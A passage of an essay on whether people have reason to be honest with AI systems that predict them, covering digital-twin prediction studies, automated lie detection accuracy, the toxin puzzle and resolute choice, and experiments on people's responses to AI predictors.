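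Suppose half of all people take one box and half take both, and the predictor forecasts each choice half the time. If one-boxing counts as +1 and two-boxing as −1, the correlation between forecast and choice is the average of their product. That product is +1 when the predictor is right and −1 when it is wrong, so a predictor with accuracy a has a correlation of 2a − 1. Equivalently, a correlation of r gives an accuracy of (1 + r)/2.

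A correlation of 0.2 therefore means 60% agreement. That is more than enough for Newcomb's original sums, but too little for the $1 and $3 that Naito and Shirado used. For the translator, 60% is exactly the point at which being reliable brings no gain.

Even 60% may be too high an estimate of the twins' accuracy, since many of the Columbia outcomes were ratings on a scale. Suppose the 0.2 is the correlation between a twin's score and a person's underlying inclination, both follow bell curves, and people say yes if their inclination is above average. A forecaster who predicts yes whenever the score is above average will then be right only 56% of the time.

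Few real choices split evenly, and when they don't, accuracy is a poor guide to how well a predictor tells people apart. Suppose 90% of claimants are honest, the agent trusts 90% of claimants, and the correlation between honesty and trust is 0.2. The agent then trusts 92% of the honest claimants and 72% of the dishonest ones, and is right in about 86% of cases. If the fast track is worth $400, and a claimant has a 92% chance of getting it with a policy of honesty and a 72% chance with a policy of padding, honesty is the better policy only if padding would bring in less than $111. With an even split, the same correlation would make the agent right only 60% of the time, but honesty would be the better policy as long as padding would bring in less than $200.

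### More favorable results

For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an AI interviewed 1,052 US adults about their lives for around two hours each. A language model then used the transcripts to answer the General Social Survey, a long-running US questionnaire, as each person. An early version of the work reported 85% accuracy. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that this means the model matched people's answers 85% as well as they matched their own when they retook the survey two weeks later, not that it got 85% of the answers right.

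The current version uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, a much newer model than GPT-4.1. It predicted 69.4% of answers correctly from the interviews alone and 72.8% when it also had people's answers to other survey questions. Participants matched their own earlier answers 79.5% of the time, so the model reached 87% of their consistency with the interviews alone and 92% with both sources. But guessing the most common answer to every question, which requires no information about the individual, gets 59.3% right, or 75% of people's own consistency. It seems fairer to measure the model's improvement over that baseline. The model covered half the distance from the baseline to people's own consistency with the interviews alone, and two thirds with both sources.

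That is much better than the Columbia twins did, perhaps partly because the questions were closer to what the AI had been given. Park and colleagues removed survey questions that overlapped with the interview, yet the transcripts still stated the answer to about one question in ten and allowed it to be inferred for about another four in ten. Even with a random 80% of each transcript removed, the AI still got 67.1% right.

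Some researchers have trained models specifically on human behavior. One such model is Centaur (2025), a version of Meta's Llama trained on people's trial-by-trial choices in psychology experiments. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) reports that it better predicts new participants and new experiments. It seems less useful outside such experiments. Peng and colleagues got worse digital twins from it than from GPT-4.1. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 models on a range of behavioral tasks. Centaur came second at reproducing the distribution of a population's answers but 18th at predicting individuals. Claude Opus 5 came first on individuals, but when given all but one of someone's answers to a personality test, it predicted the missing answer correctly only 49% of the time.

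Chiron, a model presented in *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (Ye, Huo and colleagues, November 2026), does better than general-purpose models on this kind of task. It builds an internal summary of a person from her questionnaire answers, posts or essays, then uses it to score her on 109 psychological traits and to predict answers it hasn't seen. Across 29 areas of behavior it was right 50.4% of the time, compared with 39–42% for GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. In four areas where it had not been trained to predict answers, its accuracy was 39.1%, only slightly above the best rival's 37.0%. Ye and colleagues say that nobody should use Chiron for high-stakes automated decisions, such as those in insurance.

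People are harder to predict when something might change their minds. In *HugAgent*, Li, Mo and colleagues (2025) interviewed 54 people about healthcare, surveillance cameras and zoning, then asked how a new fact or policy would affect their opinions, such as a rule that camera footage be kept for only two days. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, predicted 68.6% of these revised answers. When participants answered again two weeks later, their answers matched their earlier ones 85.7% of the time. Both figures count answers within two points on a ten-point scale as correct, and the second is based on only 13 people. Always giving the most common answer scores 58.2%, so the model closed 38% of the gap between that baseline and people's own consistency.

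### Averages, types and individuals

An AI can be excellent at predicting people in general but nearly useless at predicting any one of them. Wang and colleagues illustrate this by imagining that someone randomly shuffles simulated answers among the people they belong to. The averages stay the same, but the answers no longer show who thinks what. The team found something close to this when they rebuilt 12 behavioral studies with twins from the Columbia participants' data. The twins could reproduce average effects but gave little information about which people differed from the average.

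Predicting types of people lies in between. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports a model that got the direction of differences between groups right 84.3% of the time on opinion surveys, where predicting no difference would have scored 50%. This can be enough to make money, because a bank can raise its response rate by knowing what suits a type of customer, even if it is often wrong about individual customers. Nordqvist (2026), in *A bank tested AI customer twins for marketing*, describes a trial with about 330,000 customers in which a process that used AI twins of customers to personalize offers drew more responses than the bank's usual messages. The trial didn't separate the AI's contribution from the other changes.

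The insurer, too, could set its premiums correctly if it knew that one customer in ten pads claims, without knowing which customers do. But knowing the overall rate gives the claimant no reason to be honest, because her own conduct hardly affects it.

### Choices with money at stake

Most of these results are about questionnaire answers, which have no consequences for the person answering. Park and colleagues also had participants play five economic games for real money, including a prisoner's dilemma and both sides of a trust game. The second player in a trust game decides how much to return to someone who has already sent her money, which is close to the translator's position after she receives the advance.

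Here the interviews didn't help. Claude Opus 5.5's predictions of people's choices were off by an average of 27% of the scale when given only their demographics, and by 29% when also given their interviews and surveys. Guessing the average choice for everybody was off by 28%. People's own choices two weeks later differed from their first ones by only 21%, so the choices weren't simply random.

Park and colleagues attribute the failure to the AI's tendency to play like someone maximizing their earnings, which real people often don't do. Zhang and Ma found the same tendency in a guessing task, where every model always picked the option with the best odds, though only 30% of people do. An insurer's agent with this tendency might expect customers to pad their claims whenever it was profitable, and would then put many honest customers on the slow track. Training can overcorrect for this tendency,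 as it did with an open-weight model that learned from other participants' choices, became too generous, and gave nearly everyone the same answer.

A person's other choices seem to predict their choices better than interviews do. In *Tabular Foundation Models and the Unity of Economic Behaviour*, Aguiar (2026) used data from 1,000 US adults who had made real-money decisions about risk, delay, losses and sharing. He hid all of a person's decisions of one kind and had Google's TabFM, a model for data in tables, predict them from that person's other decisions and from what 100 other people had chosen in the hidden tasks. Its average error was 17% smaller than the error from guessing the typical choice. The improvement disappeared when Aguiar shuffled the visible decisions among participants, so it must have come from each person's own decisions. Facts such as age, education and income barely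 improved the predictions.

An AI system can probably predict a person best from a record of what she did in the same situation. In the economic games that Huang and colleagues used, the best model missed a player's next move by 17.7 points out of 100 when it had seen her earlier rounds, but missed her opening move by 24.8 points when it had seen only how she played other games. An insurer with a customer's past claims has a record from the same situation, while one with only her messages has at best a record from other situations.

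None of Aguiar's tasks gave people a chance to lie, however, and honesty may be especially hard to predict. Peng and colleagues found that their twins were worse at telling people apart on questions where some answers make a better impression than others. The twins tended to give the answer that looks good.

### Whether the forecasts follow a person's reasoning

The Columbia twins seem to have relied mostly on demographics. On average, their answers differed by 13% of the scale from those of twins given only the 14 demographic facts, and by 25% from the real people's answers. They were also more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics, so a reason to be honest that depended on such forecasts would be stronger for some customers than for others.

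Richer data and a newer model can change this. When given both interview and survey data, the agents that Park and colleagues built agreed with the person slightly more often than with a forecast from her demographics. Aguiar's shuffling test supports the same conclusion. So the best current systems use information about the individual, but they could do that without following her reasoning.

Li and colleagues tested this more directly by varying the information OpenAI's GPT-4o had when it predicted people's revised opinions. It scored 63.1% with the person's own interview on the topic, 39.8% with only their demographics, and 39.3% with someone else's interview on the same topic. A model that had learned how a person thinks should be able to use their interview about cameras to help predict their opinions on zoning, but GPT-4o scored only 44.6% when the person's interview was on a different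 topic. Li and colleagues conclude that the models match new questions to things the person has said on the same subject. GPT-4o is now an old model, and a stronger one might transfer more between topics.

GPT-4o also tended to predict that people's opinions would not change. On healthcare, it was right only 49% of the time about whether someone had changed her mind, though it was good at predicting the direction of the change. This matters for predicting honesty, because a customer who has never had the chance to pad a large claim may not know herself what she would do if she had it.

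A follower of functional decision theory would therefore place current systems somewhere between the insurer that goes by postcode and the second calculator. Their forecasts depend partly on what a person has said and done, but there is little evidence yet that they work through the same steps the person does when deciding.

### Comparing AI with people who know the person

An AI can predict a person better than she predicts herself without predicting her better than her husband does. The studies by Park, Li and their colleagues can't show how AI compares with a spouse, because they checked its predictions against participants' own later answers. *Identity from the Outside* makes a similar point about the 85% figure, which comes from matching recorded answers rather than from a test judged by people who know the person intimately.

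People's own consistency is not an upper bound on how accurately they can be predicted, though Li and colleagues treat it as one. Suppose someone answers yes to a question nine times out of ten, depending on her mood. Her answers on two occasions will agree 82% of the time, while a forecaster who always predicts yes will be right 90% of the time. An AI or a spouse could therefore beat people's consistency merely by knowing their usual answers.

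There is also some evidence on how well people predict AI, the other half of predictive asymmetry. Kandul, Micheli and colleagues (2023), in *Human control redressed*, showed 119 students the first part of spaceship landings in a video game and paid them for guessing which would succeed. When the students knew who was flying, they correctly judged 70% of a human pilot's successful landings and 66% of the failed ones, compared with 62% and 54% for an AI pilot. They didn't notice that they were worse at predicting the AI. The AI pilot was a small game-playing network, so people might do better or worse with a language model. But when Peng and colleagues asked 68 experts, mainly scholars and managers, to predict average effects in five studies, the experts' estimates were also more accurate for the humans than for the twins.

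There is stronger evidence that people predict AI poorly than that AI predicts individuals better than other people can. To test the second claim, researchers could recruit 1,000 people who each bring a spouse and a close friend. Each participant would play a game in which she could earn real money by misreporting a number on her screen. The researchers could check the number afterwards. Before the game, the AI would read her messages, and then the AI, the spouse and the friend would each estimate how likely she was to report truthfully. A stranger would read the same messages and make an estimate too, to show whether any advantage the AI had came from reading better or from having more to read than the spouse and friend.

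A sample of 1,000 participants would measure each forecaster's accuracy to within about three percentage points. The researchers would need to score the forecasts separately for people who told the truth and people who lied, since an AI that predicted honesty for everyone would look accurate if most people were honest. To test whether the AI's forecasts reflected people's reasoning, they could tell a random half of the participants that the money came out of a charity's budget, and have every forecaster predict whom this would sway. An AI that beat the spouses at both tasks would be a superhuman predictor of individuals, at least when it comes to lying for money.

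## Whether machine lie detection makes honesty pay

Suppose the insurer's agent now reads each finished claim and pays at once only if it finds no lie, instead of sorting customers in advance by how honest it expects them to be. Adding the carpet now affects how the agent responds, because it judges the claim the customer actually writes. Followers of causal, evidential and functional decision theory all count that effect, so they all leave the carpet out if the agent is likely enough to flag the claim and a flag is costly enough.

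The honesty condition, g < V(h/d − 1), still applies, but h is now the chance that a truthful claim passes and d the chance that a false one does. V is the value of fast payment, and g is what the lie adds. Causal theorists can apply this version even while filling in the form, so a good lie detector could give people a reason to be honest even if Newcomb's problem remains unsettled.

Lie detection is sometimes used to make a prediction, as when Parfit's driver judges whether the man's promise to pay her is a lie and uses that judgment to predict whether he will pay. Even then, the decision theories disagree about whether he should pay her.

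### Twenty-five years of detectors that read text

*A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) reviews 289 reports on software that tries to tell lies from truths by their wording. It pools the results of 3,653 models and estimates an average accuracy of 74.4% when half the statements are lies. Unaided people do little better than chance, while trained people who score statements by hand, for example for detail, reach about 70%. Because software and hand scoring reach such similar accuracy, Loconte and colleagues suspect a ceiling of 70–75%.

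Better language technology has hardly improved lie detection. Transformer models such as Google's BERT, which researchers usually train on examples of lies and truths, did 3.5 percentage points better than simple statistical models. Large language models did 1.2 points worse, but that result comes from only 12 reports, mostly of models that researchers prompted but did not train for the task. The literature search also ended in March 2025.

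Even 74.4% may be too high. Accuracy was 4.7 points lower when researchers tested a model on a different dataset from the one they had trained it on, and fewer than a quarter of all models had such a test. Only 12.5% of the reports used fully verifiable statements. In another 26%, researchers inferred which statements were lies, sometimes from the opinions of human raters, who are bad at detecting lies. About a quarter of the reports used hotel reviews, with genuine ones from TripAdvisor and fake ones from paid online workers, so a model could do well just by recognizing the source.

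Nearly two thirds of the reports were about outright fabrication, but real liars more often add a false detail to a true account, which is harder to detect. The invented carpet is this kind of lie, since the burst pipe, the date and the ruined sofa are all real.

### Language models as judges of honesty

In *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, Markowitz and Levine (2026) had four language models judge 700 statements, about half of them lies. The statements included hotel reviews, opinions about friends, court testimony and interviews with students who denied cheating. Over 39,200 judgments, the models were right 54.6% of the time, about as often as people are. They judged 58.3% of the statements to be true. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most accurate of the four and also the most likely to judge a statement true.

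Each time, the models also worked from one of seven theories of deception. Average accuracy varied only from 50.9% to 58.8% between theories, but the share of statements judged true ranged from 32% to 88%. So the theory mainly changed how suspicious the models were. An insurer that rewrites its agent's instructions might change how many customers the agent accuses without making it better at identifying liars.

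Language models usually lean towards believing what they are told. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) cites tests in which early models showed truth-bias rates of 67–99%. It also cites a 2025 comparison in which the rate was 59.3% for reasoning models and 71.0% for other models.

But the lean can reverse with the setting. *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments* (Markowitz and Levine, 2025) reports 12 earlier studies using Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, an older model. It believed 71.7% of statements about friends but judged that more than three quarters of people interrogated about cheating were lying. *Can AI tell when someone's lying?* (Higley, 2025) reports that in one of these studies, the model was right about 85.8% of lies but only 19.5% of truths. If the insurer's agent performed like that, it would stop most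 liars but also most honest claimants. If fast payment were worth $400, honesty would then be the better policy only when padding brought in less than $149.

Some results are better. Miah, Anika and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o some labelled examples, and it then correctly classified 80% of trial transcripts, 75% of hotel reviews and 56% of statements about friends. A version of Meta's Llama 3.1 trained on the hotel reviews reached 92%. The trial labels came from the verdicts, so a model could score well on the transcripts by recognizing a weak defence, without detecting any lies. Having the models explain their judgments didn't consistently help.

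*What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025) found that models, in their explanations, treated factual accuracy and a sincere tone as signs of honesty, which may be why they make mistakes. They could judge an honest claimant a liar because she misremembers the price of her sofa, and believe a liar who sounds warm and coherent. Today's strongest models may do better than the ones in these studies, but not by much if the wording of a lie contains little evidence of deception.

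Liars can also adapt. In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026) found that both people and language models could reword statements so that a detector misjudged many of them.

### When most accusations are wrong

Most lie detection tests use equal numbers of lies and truths, but most communication is honest. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025) cites research suggesting that lies are fairly rare and come mainly from a few prolific liars.

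Suppose 100 of 1,000 insurance claims contain a lie, and the agent correctly classifies 74.4% of both the false and the truthful claims. It flags about 74 of the 100 false claims and about 230 of the 900 truthful ones, so about 24% of its 304 accusations are correct. If just one claim in 100 contained a lie, about 3% would be correct. At the original rate of one in ten, the agent would have to classify 90% of each kind correctly for half its accusations to be correct.

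The agent is more reliable when it passes a claim than when it flags one. Fewer than 4% of the claims it passes contain a lie, compared with 10% of all claims. An insurer could sensibly pay the passed claims at once and look more closely at the flagged ones, but it could not fairly treat a flag as proof of a lie.

Real detectors may perform poorly on such lopsided data. In the meta-analysis, models averaged 83.6% accuracy when one kind of statement made up 90% of the data, which is lower than the 90% they would have scored by always guessing the more common kind.

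False accusations weaken the reason to be honest, because an honest claimant may lose her fast payment anyway. If the agent correctly judges 74.4% of truthful claims and 74.4% of false ones, honesty is the better policy as long as the temptation to lie is below about $760. If the agent caught just as many lies but wrongly flagged half of all truthful claims, that limit would fall to about $380.

An insurer that knows three quarters of its flags are wrong will also probably attach only mild consequences to them, such as asking for a receipt. If avoiding that request is worth $40 to a claimant, honesty is the better policy only when lying would gain them less than about $76.

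A harsh rule can do just as badly over time. Suppose the insurer permanently withdraws fast payment after one flag, and the agent's errors are independent. An honest customer then has only a 5% chance of keeping fast payment through ten claims. Once she loses it, the threat of losing it no longer gives her a reason to be honest.

### What people do with a machine's verdict

In many settings a person decides whether to act on the detector's output. Von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues (2024), in *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*, tested how a detector changes people's willingness to accuse others of lying. They had participants write one true and one false statement about their weekend plans, then trained a detector on the statements. It correctly identified 80.8% of the lies but only 52.9% of the true statements.

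Another 2,040 people judged one statement each. They knew that half of all the statements were lies, and they earned £0.50 for a correct judgment. The statement's writer could lose a bonus if the judge accused them of lying. Without the detector, only 19% of judges made an accusation. When everyone saw the detector's verdict, 30% did. In another group, judges could buy the verdict for £0.05. About a third bought it, and 58% of them made an accusation.

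Buyers followed a verdict of "lie" 85% of the time, while people who saw it without asking followed it 40% of the time. This was not simply because buyers were more suspicious people. In a fourth group, judges could request the verdict but never received it, and those who requested it accused others only slightly more often than those who didn't, a difference that could be chance.

The published accusation rates and accuracies also show how each arrangement treated honest and dishonest writers.

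| Judges' access to the detector | Truthful writers accused | Lying writers accused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23% | 16% |
| Everyone sees the verdict | 24% | 37% |
| Judges can buy the verdict | 31% | 33% |

Some of these differences could be due to chance. When everyone saw the verdict, liars were clearly more likely to be accused than honest writers. When the verdict was for sale, accusations rose by about as much, but honest writers were almost as likely to be accused as liars. The risk of accusation would then have given a writer hardly any reason to choose the truth over a lie. But the researchers told the writers when to lie, so the experiment can't show whether a detector makes people more honest.

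A 2025 experiment by Loconte and colleagues found a similar reluctance to accuse. They showed 373 people statements about experiences such as car accidents and surgery, along with verdicts from a made-up AI. Some participants learned that the AI was 89% accurate, others that it was 54% accurate. Both groups resisted verdicts of "lie" more than verdicts of "true", and their judgments moved furthest from the AI's accusations when the AI was most confident. Given one true and one false statement, the more accurate AI alone would have rated the true one as more credible about 90% of the time, compared with about 76% for people who had its help.

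Human review therefore protects some honest people but lets more liars through. Unless its designers made it as cautious about accusing people as human reviewers are, a fully automated claims agent would deter more lying but also accuse more honest customers.

### Weak, good and near-perfect detection

The table shows how the claimant's incentives change with the detector's accuracy. The detector is equally accurate on truthful and false claims, fast payment is worth $400, and one claim in ten contains a lie.

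| Accuracy | Honest claims flagged | Accusations that are correct | Honesty wins while the lie gains less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 45% | 12% | $89 |
| 74.4% | 26% | 24% | $763 |
| 90% | 10% | 50% | $3,200 |
| 99% | 1% | 92% | $39,200 |

At 55% accuracy, close to what Markowitz and Levine found for language models in 2026, the detector deters only small lies and wrongly flags almost half of honest customers. At 99%, hardly anyone would gain by padding an ordinary claim. The table assumes, however, that liars don't change how they lie and that the insurer keeps treating unflagged claims the same way.

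*Bayesian Persuasion with Lie Detection* (Min and Ederer, 2025) drops the first assumption. In its model, a sender decides in advance how often to lie, and a receiver who knows that rate decides whether to act on what he hears. To illustrate the result, suppose a used-car dealer has 100 cars, of which 30 are sound, and customers will buy a car he calls sound if it is at least 50% likely to be sound. Without a detector, he calls all 30 sound cars sound and falsely calls 30 of the other 70 sound, so he sells 60 cars.

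Now customers get a detector that catches half of all lies and never flags a true statement. If the dealer lied as often as before, it would expose 15 of his lies, and 67% of the unflagged cars he called sound would be sound. Because customers would have more reason to trust his unflagged claims, he can lie more often. He lies about 60 cars, and the detector exposes 30 of those lies and misses the other 30. He again sells 60 cars, half of them bad, so his customers are no better off.

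The dealer can compensate like this until the detector catches four lies in seven (57%). By then he is lying about every bad car, so any further improvement in the detector reduces his sales and helps his customers. The threshold depends on the invented numbers, but the pattern holds generally in the basic model. Min and Ederer find that detection doesn't change either side's payoff in versions with more possible states or messages.

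Their dealer loses only the sale when a customer catches him lying. A fine or a lost reputation would push him towards honesty, as it does the claimant in the table. So a weak detector does more good when being caught brings an added penalty, but its false accusations also do the most harm in those cases.

### Other ways to mislead

People who expect a detector can stop lying without becoming honest, for example by being vague. *Cheap talk and Lie detection* (Sadakane and Tam, 2022) models a sender who wants to make a good impression and a receiver who can pay to check a claim. In the arrangement that is best for the receiver, senders with the best news make precise, true claims. Senders with the worst news make the same claims falsely, and the receiver checks some of these claims at random. Senders in the middle say something vague, which the receiver never checks. Similarly, an insurance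 claimant might write that water damaged "several furnishings" and hope that the insurer offers a standard sum.

She could also mislead the insurer with true statements. "The water covered the living-room floor, where we had a $300 carpet" is true even if she sold the carpet last year. A perfect detector of false sentences would not flag it, and the insurer may still pay. *Truth and Deception* (2026) models the costs of lying and of deceiving separately. In its model, raising the cost of deception makes the sender's messages more informative, while raising the cost of lying has more complicated effects. An insurer that wants accurate claims should therefore penalize claimants for creating false impressions, even though these are harder to detect automatically.

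A third substitute is silence, such as leaving a question about earlier leaks blank. If the insurer treats blanks as admissions, honest people have to answer too, as in the unravelling of privacy. But a detector that often accuses honest people gives them a reason to keep quiet as well. Suppose a false flag costs an honest claimant $300 in time and worry. With a 26% chance of one, filing any claim costs her about $77 on average, so she does better not to report losses smaller than that. If the insurer then treats her silence as guilt, it repeats the detector's mistake of accusing an honest person.

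Self-deception is a more speculative concern. Loconte and colleagues treat lying as trying to convince someone of something you know is false. A claimant who convinces herself that a $300 carpet cost $600 isn't lying in that sense, and even an ideal lie detector should clear her. If detectors became common, people who misremember in their own favor would have an advantage over people who remember accurately and lie.

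Some people may become honest, and their beliefs about detection could matter more than its accuracy. Gneezy and Serra-Garcia (2025), in *Truth Is (Wrongly) Believed To Be More Persuasive*, had people record true and false video messages about news events. The senders wrongly expected viewers to find their true messages more believable. Most told the truth when they had to persuade viewers, despite a financial incentive to lie, but most lied when they didn't have to persuade anyone. An insurer that announces a lie detector might therefore get more honest claims even if the detector is poor, at least until customers learn how often it misses lies.

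### Checking statements against records

The limit on how accurately lies can be detected from wording alone need not apply to an AI that can compare a statement with other facts. Markowitz and Levine (2026) point out that evidence and confessions are the two best ways to detect deception, and that tests like theirs exclude both. A claims agent with access to bank statements, receipts and dated photographs could check them for evidence of the carpet.

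Suppose 90% of real carpets leave some trace in such records, and the agent mistakenly finds a trace of 5% of invented ones. If one claim in ten includes an invented carpet, finding no trace raises the chance that the carpet is invented from 10% to 51%. A flag from the text detector alone raises it to only 24%. If the two kinds of evidence are independent, a flag and a missing trace together raise it to 75%. Finding a trace lowers the chance to below 1%, so most honest claimants can clear themselves whatever their writing sounds like.

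A long record could also help when judging honesty from wording. Over ten claims, a detector with 74.4% accuracy would on average flag an honest customer two or three times and someone who lied in every claim seven or eight times. This works only if the errors are independent. If a customer's ordinary way of writing looks deceptive, the detector may flag every claim, and the record would then make an honest person look like a habitual liar.

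Records also have gaps. In the carpet example, one honest claimant in ten has no trace to show, perhaps because she paid cash. Avoiding suspicion also requires letting the AI read a great deal about you, and people who value being hard to predict have reason to refuse.

As an AI gets better at checking facts, decision theory matters less to the claimant, because even a follower of CDT leaves the invented carpet out of the claim if the agent will probably catch the lie. Fact-checking protects the agent less against the translator who asks for her fee in advance. The agent can check what she says about her past work, but there is no delivery to check until Friday. If she sincerely promises on Monday to deliver the text and decides on Thursday to keep the money without delivering, she has told no lie for a detector to find. The agent could have protected itself only by predicting that she would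 change her mind.

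## Whether people can hold to a policy that a predictor would reward

The translator was honest on Monday but changed her mind on Thursday. The argument that people should be reliably honest with a good predictor works only if they can adopt a policy to win its trust and still follow it once they are trusted. The toxin puzzle, which Spohn used in his argument for one-boxing, suggests that this is harder than it sounds.

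### A prize for an intention

In the original version, Kavka's *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983), a billionaire offers a woman $1 million if, at midnight, she intends to drink a toxin the next afternoon. The toxin would make her painfully ill for a day. If a brain scanner detects the intention, the money will be in her account by ten in the morning, and she can keep it without drinking.

She would gladly be ill for a day for $1 million. But she knows that by the afternoon, drinking will gain her nothing, so she expects not to drink. Someone who expects not to drink doesn't really intend to. She can't solve this by forming the intention now and dropping it after midnight, because that is a plan not to drink. Kavka concludes that people's reasons for acting limit what they can intend, just as their evidence limits what they can believe. According to *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?*, most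 philosophers agree that ordinary rational people couldn't form this intention just by deciding to.

A claimant who wants to be honest only for the sake of the fast track is in much the same position. The insurer's agent rewards her in January for what it predicts she will do in June, when leaving out the carpet will cost her $300 and gain her nothing. Most claimants have some other reason to be honest, such as a dislike of lying, so honesty is easier to intend than drinking poison. But her position is harder in another way, because the agent is predicting what she will do, whereas the woman in Kavka's puzzle gets her money for a sincere intention even if she pours the toxin away the next day. If the claimant sincerely intends to be honest but will change her mind in June, a good enough agent will put her on the slow track.

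*Mathematizing the Toxin Puzzle* (Wapner, 2024) replaces the scanner with a fallible lie detector. In its example, a day's illness is as bad as losing $100,000, and the detector recognizes 90% of true statements and 80% of lies. Someone who intends to drink and says so can expect $800,000 after allowing for the illness, compared with $200,000 for someone who only claims to intend it. With these stakes, drinking is the better policy as long as the detector is right more than 55% of the time about both truths and lies. But Wapner thinks a rational person can't act on this calculation, because she knows on the day of the test that she will have no reason to drink two days later, so she can only lie and hope the detector misses it. He knows of no experiment that has tried this with real people.

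He compares the puzzle to a golf swing. The follow-through comes after the ball has left the club, so it can't affect where the ball goes, yet a golfer who knows she can't follow through won't swing properly. Honesty may work similarly if the messages a customer writes in January differ depending on whether she will be truthful in June.

### Resolute choice

Edward McClennen thinks a rational person can get the million by sticking to her plan and drinking the toxin. He calls this resolute choice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007), he and Gauthier hold that being rational means deliberating in the way that best serves one's concerns, even when the resulting act doesn't serve them best. People who stick to plans that they did well to adopt get the money and a day's illness. They do much better than people who judge each act separately, who never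 form the intention to drink and so never get the money. McClennen and Gauthier conclude that drinking the toxin is rational, even rationally required.

This looks like stubbornness to many philosophers, since the woman makes herself ill when she already has the money and nobody wants her to. In his lecture notes *Strength of Will* (2009), the philosopher Richard Holton frames the complaint in terms of agency, saying that someone who chooses this way seems like a machine locked into its plan. Schwarz made the same complaint about people who bind themselves to take one box.

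Michael Bratman, another philosopher of planning, takes a middle position. He thinks people should generally stick to a plan if they would be glad at the end that they had, and would regret it if they hadn't. Someone saving for retirement passes this test. The toxin drinker fails it, because she ends the day ill and with no more than the million she had that morning, and Bratman thinks it would be irrational for her to drink. The claimant has reason to stick to her plan if she would later be ashamed of inventing a carpet, but not if she would only be pleased about the $300.

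### Leaving the question closed

*How Is Strength of Will Possible?* (Holton 2003) defends something close to resolute choice but concedes much of the charge against it. Holton defines a resolution as an intention formed to withstand desires that one expects to have later. A smoker who resolved to quit and then lights up is weak-willed, whereas a diner who settles on one restaurant and then prefers another is only fickle. Holton agrees that sticking to a resolution can be a fault. A man who resolves on a whim to go two days without water, and is desperately thirsty after one, is being stubborn if he carries on.

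His reply to the charge depends on the difference between revising a resolution, which means changing it, and reconsidering it, which means suspending it and asking again what to do. He thinks that someone who reopens the question may well find that she should give in, but that it can be rational for her not to reopen it. He imagines a god who punishes people for every correct long division. Training themselves to get the answers wrong would be irrational, but avoiding long division would not. On this account, the claimant can't create a reason to leave out the carpet just by resolving to, but her resolution does give her a reason not to start wondering about it.

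Holton draws on the psychologist Walter Mischel's experiments with young children, who could have one cookie right away or two if they waited for an adult to come in. Children who could see the cookies were far worse at waiting. The successful ones covered their eyes, sang or made up games, and one took a nap. A claimant could do something similar by listing what was in the room without working out how much a claim for a carpet would pay. Holton also thought that willpower tires like a muscle, but that idea rested on experiments whose main effect almost vanished when more than 20 laboratories tried to reproduce it in 2016. His point about reconsidering doesn't depend on that idea.

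In his later work, Holton treats a resolution as a pair of intentions, one to do the thing and a second to protect the first from temptation. Liberman (2016), in *Reconsidering Resolutions*, objects that temptation can undermine the second intention as easily as the first. *Resolution and Resolve* (2023) adds that extra reasons for the second intention won't be enough, because temptation makes the reasons for giving in so vivid. This seems a bigger problem for smokers, who may want a cigarette many times a day for months, than for a claimant who has the form open for half an hour.

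Holton thinks that if the woman in the toxin puzzle reconsiders, she should decide not to drink. He is unsure whether she may refuse to reconsider, and he doesn't claim to have solved the puzzle. Such offers are so rare that nobody has a habit of honoring them, and by the time she asks whether to reconsider, she is already doing so. But if people regularly had to intend some pointless suffering to get food, parents would bring up their children not to reconsider, and Holton would call that habit rational. In his realistic example, two people agree to do each other an onerous favor, and one has to go first. Both gain if the second person is known for not reconsidering such agreements. Honesty with AI systems looks more like these favors than like the toxin puzzle, at least for someone whose claims, loans and job applications all go through systems that forecast their honesty.

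### What people did when told that an AI had predicted them

Naito and Shirado tested whether people will give up a sure gain because of a prediction that has already been made. They recruited 1,305 participants online for four studies. Three of the studies used their version of Newcomb's problem, with a sure $1 and a possible $3. No AI system made predictions in any of the studies, so the results concern only what people believe about AI and how they respond to it.

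| Study | One-boxing with an AI predictor | One-boxing in comparison groups |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1 (200 people) | 41% | 26% with a random wheel |
| Study 2, no interaction (601 people in both versions) | 45% | 15% with a random generator |
| Study 2, after an interaction | 42% | 15% with a random generator |
| Study 3, imagined situations (303 people) | 27% | 11% with no prediction, 37% with a human expert |

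In Study 1, the supposed predictor was a picture of a robot whose eyes followed the participant's cursor. In one version of Study 2, participants first chatted with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 about the last expensive thing they had bought and how they felt about luck and regret. The model then described their personality and claimed to know what they would do next. People who had only read that an AI system was predicting them one-boxed just as often as those who had the chat.

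Some participants gave up the dollar even when a random device had filled the box, so one-boxing can't always be a response to prediction. A few may have misunderstood the game or enjoyed the gamble. Compared with the random-device groups, mentioning an AI predictor raised one-boxing by 15 percentage points in Study 1 and by 27 to 30 points in Study 2. Naito and Shirado calculate that one-boxing on this scale lowers people's average earnings by 10.7% if the AI always predicts one-boxing, and by 42.9% if it always predicts two-boxing.

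Study 3 used three everyday versions of the problem. In one, a company has already decided whether to offer the participant a job, based on a prediction of whether she will interview elsewhere, and another firm has now invited her to an interview. In another, a phone company has reserved a discount for customers it predicts will use little data, and she can claim a free data coupon. In the third, a freelancer may lose priority for a well-paid task if the platform predicts that she will also apply for a badly paid one. People gave up the extra option more often when a human expert had made the prediction than when an AI had. Some of those who distrusted the AI said they would rather have a person decide. Nobody's pay depended on these answers, so a real job applicant might behave differently.

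### Why believing in the AI's accuracy doesn't explain the choices

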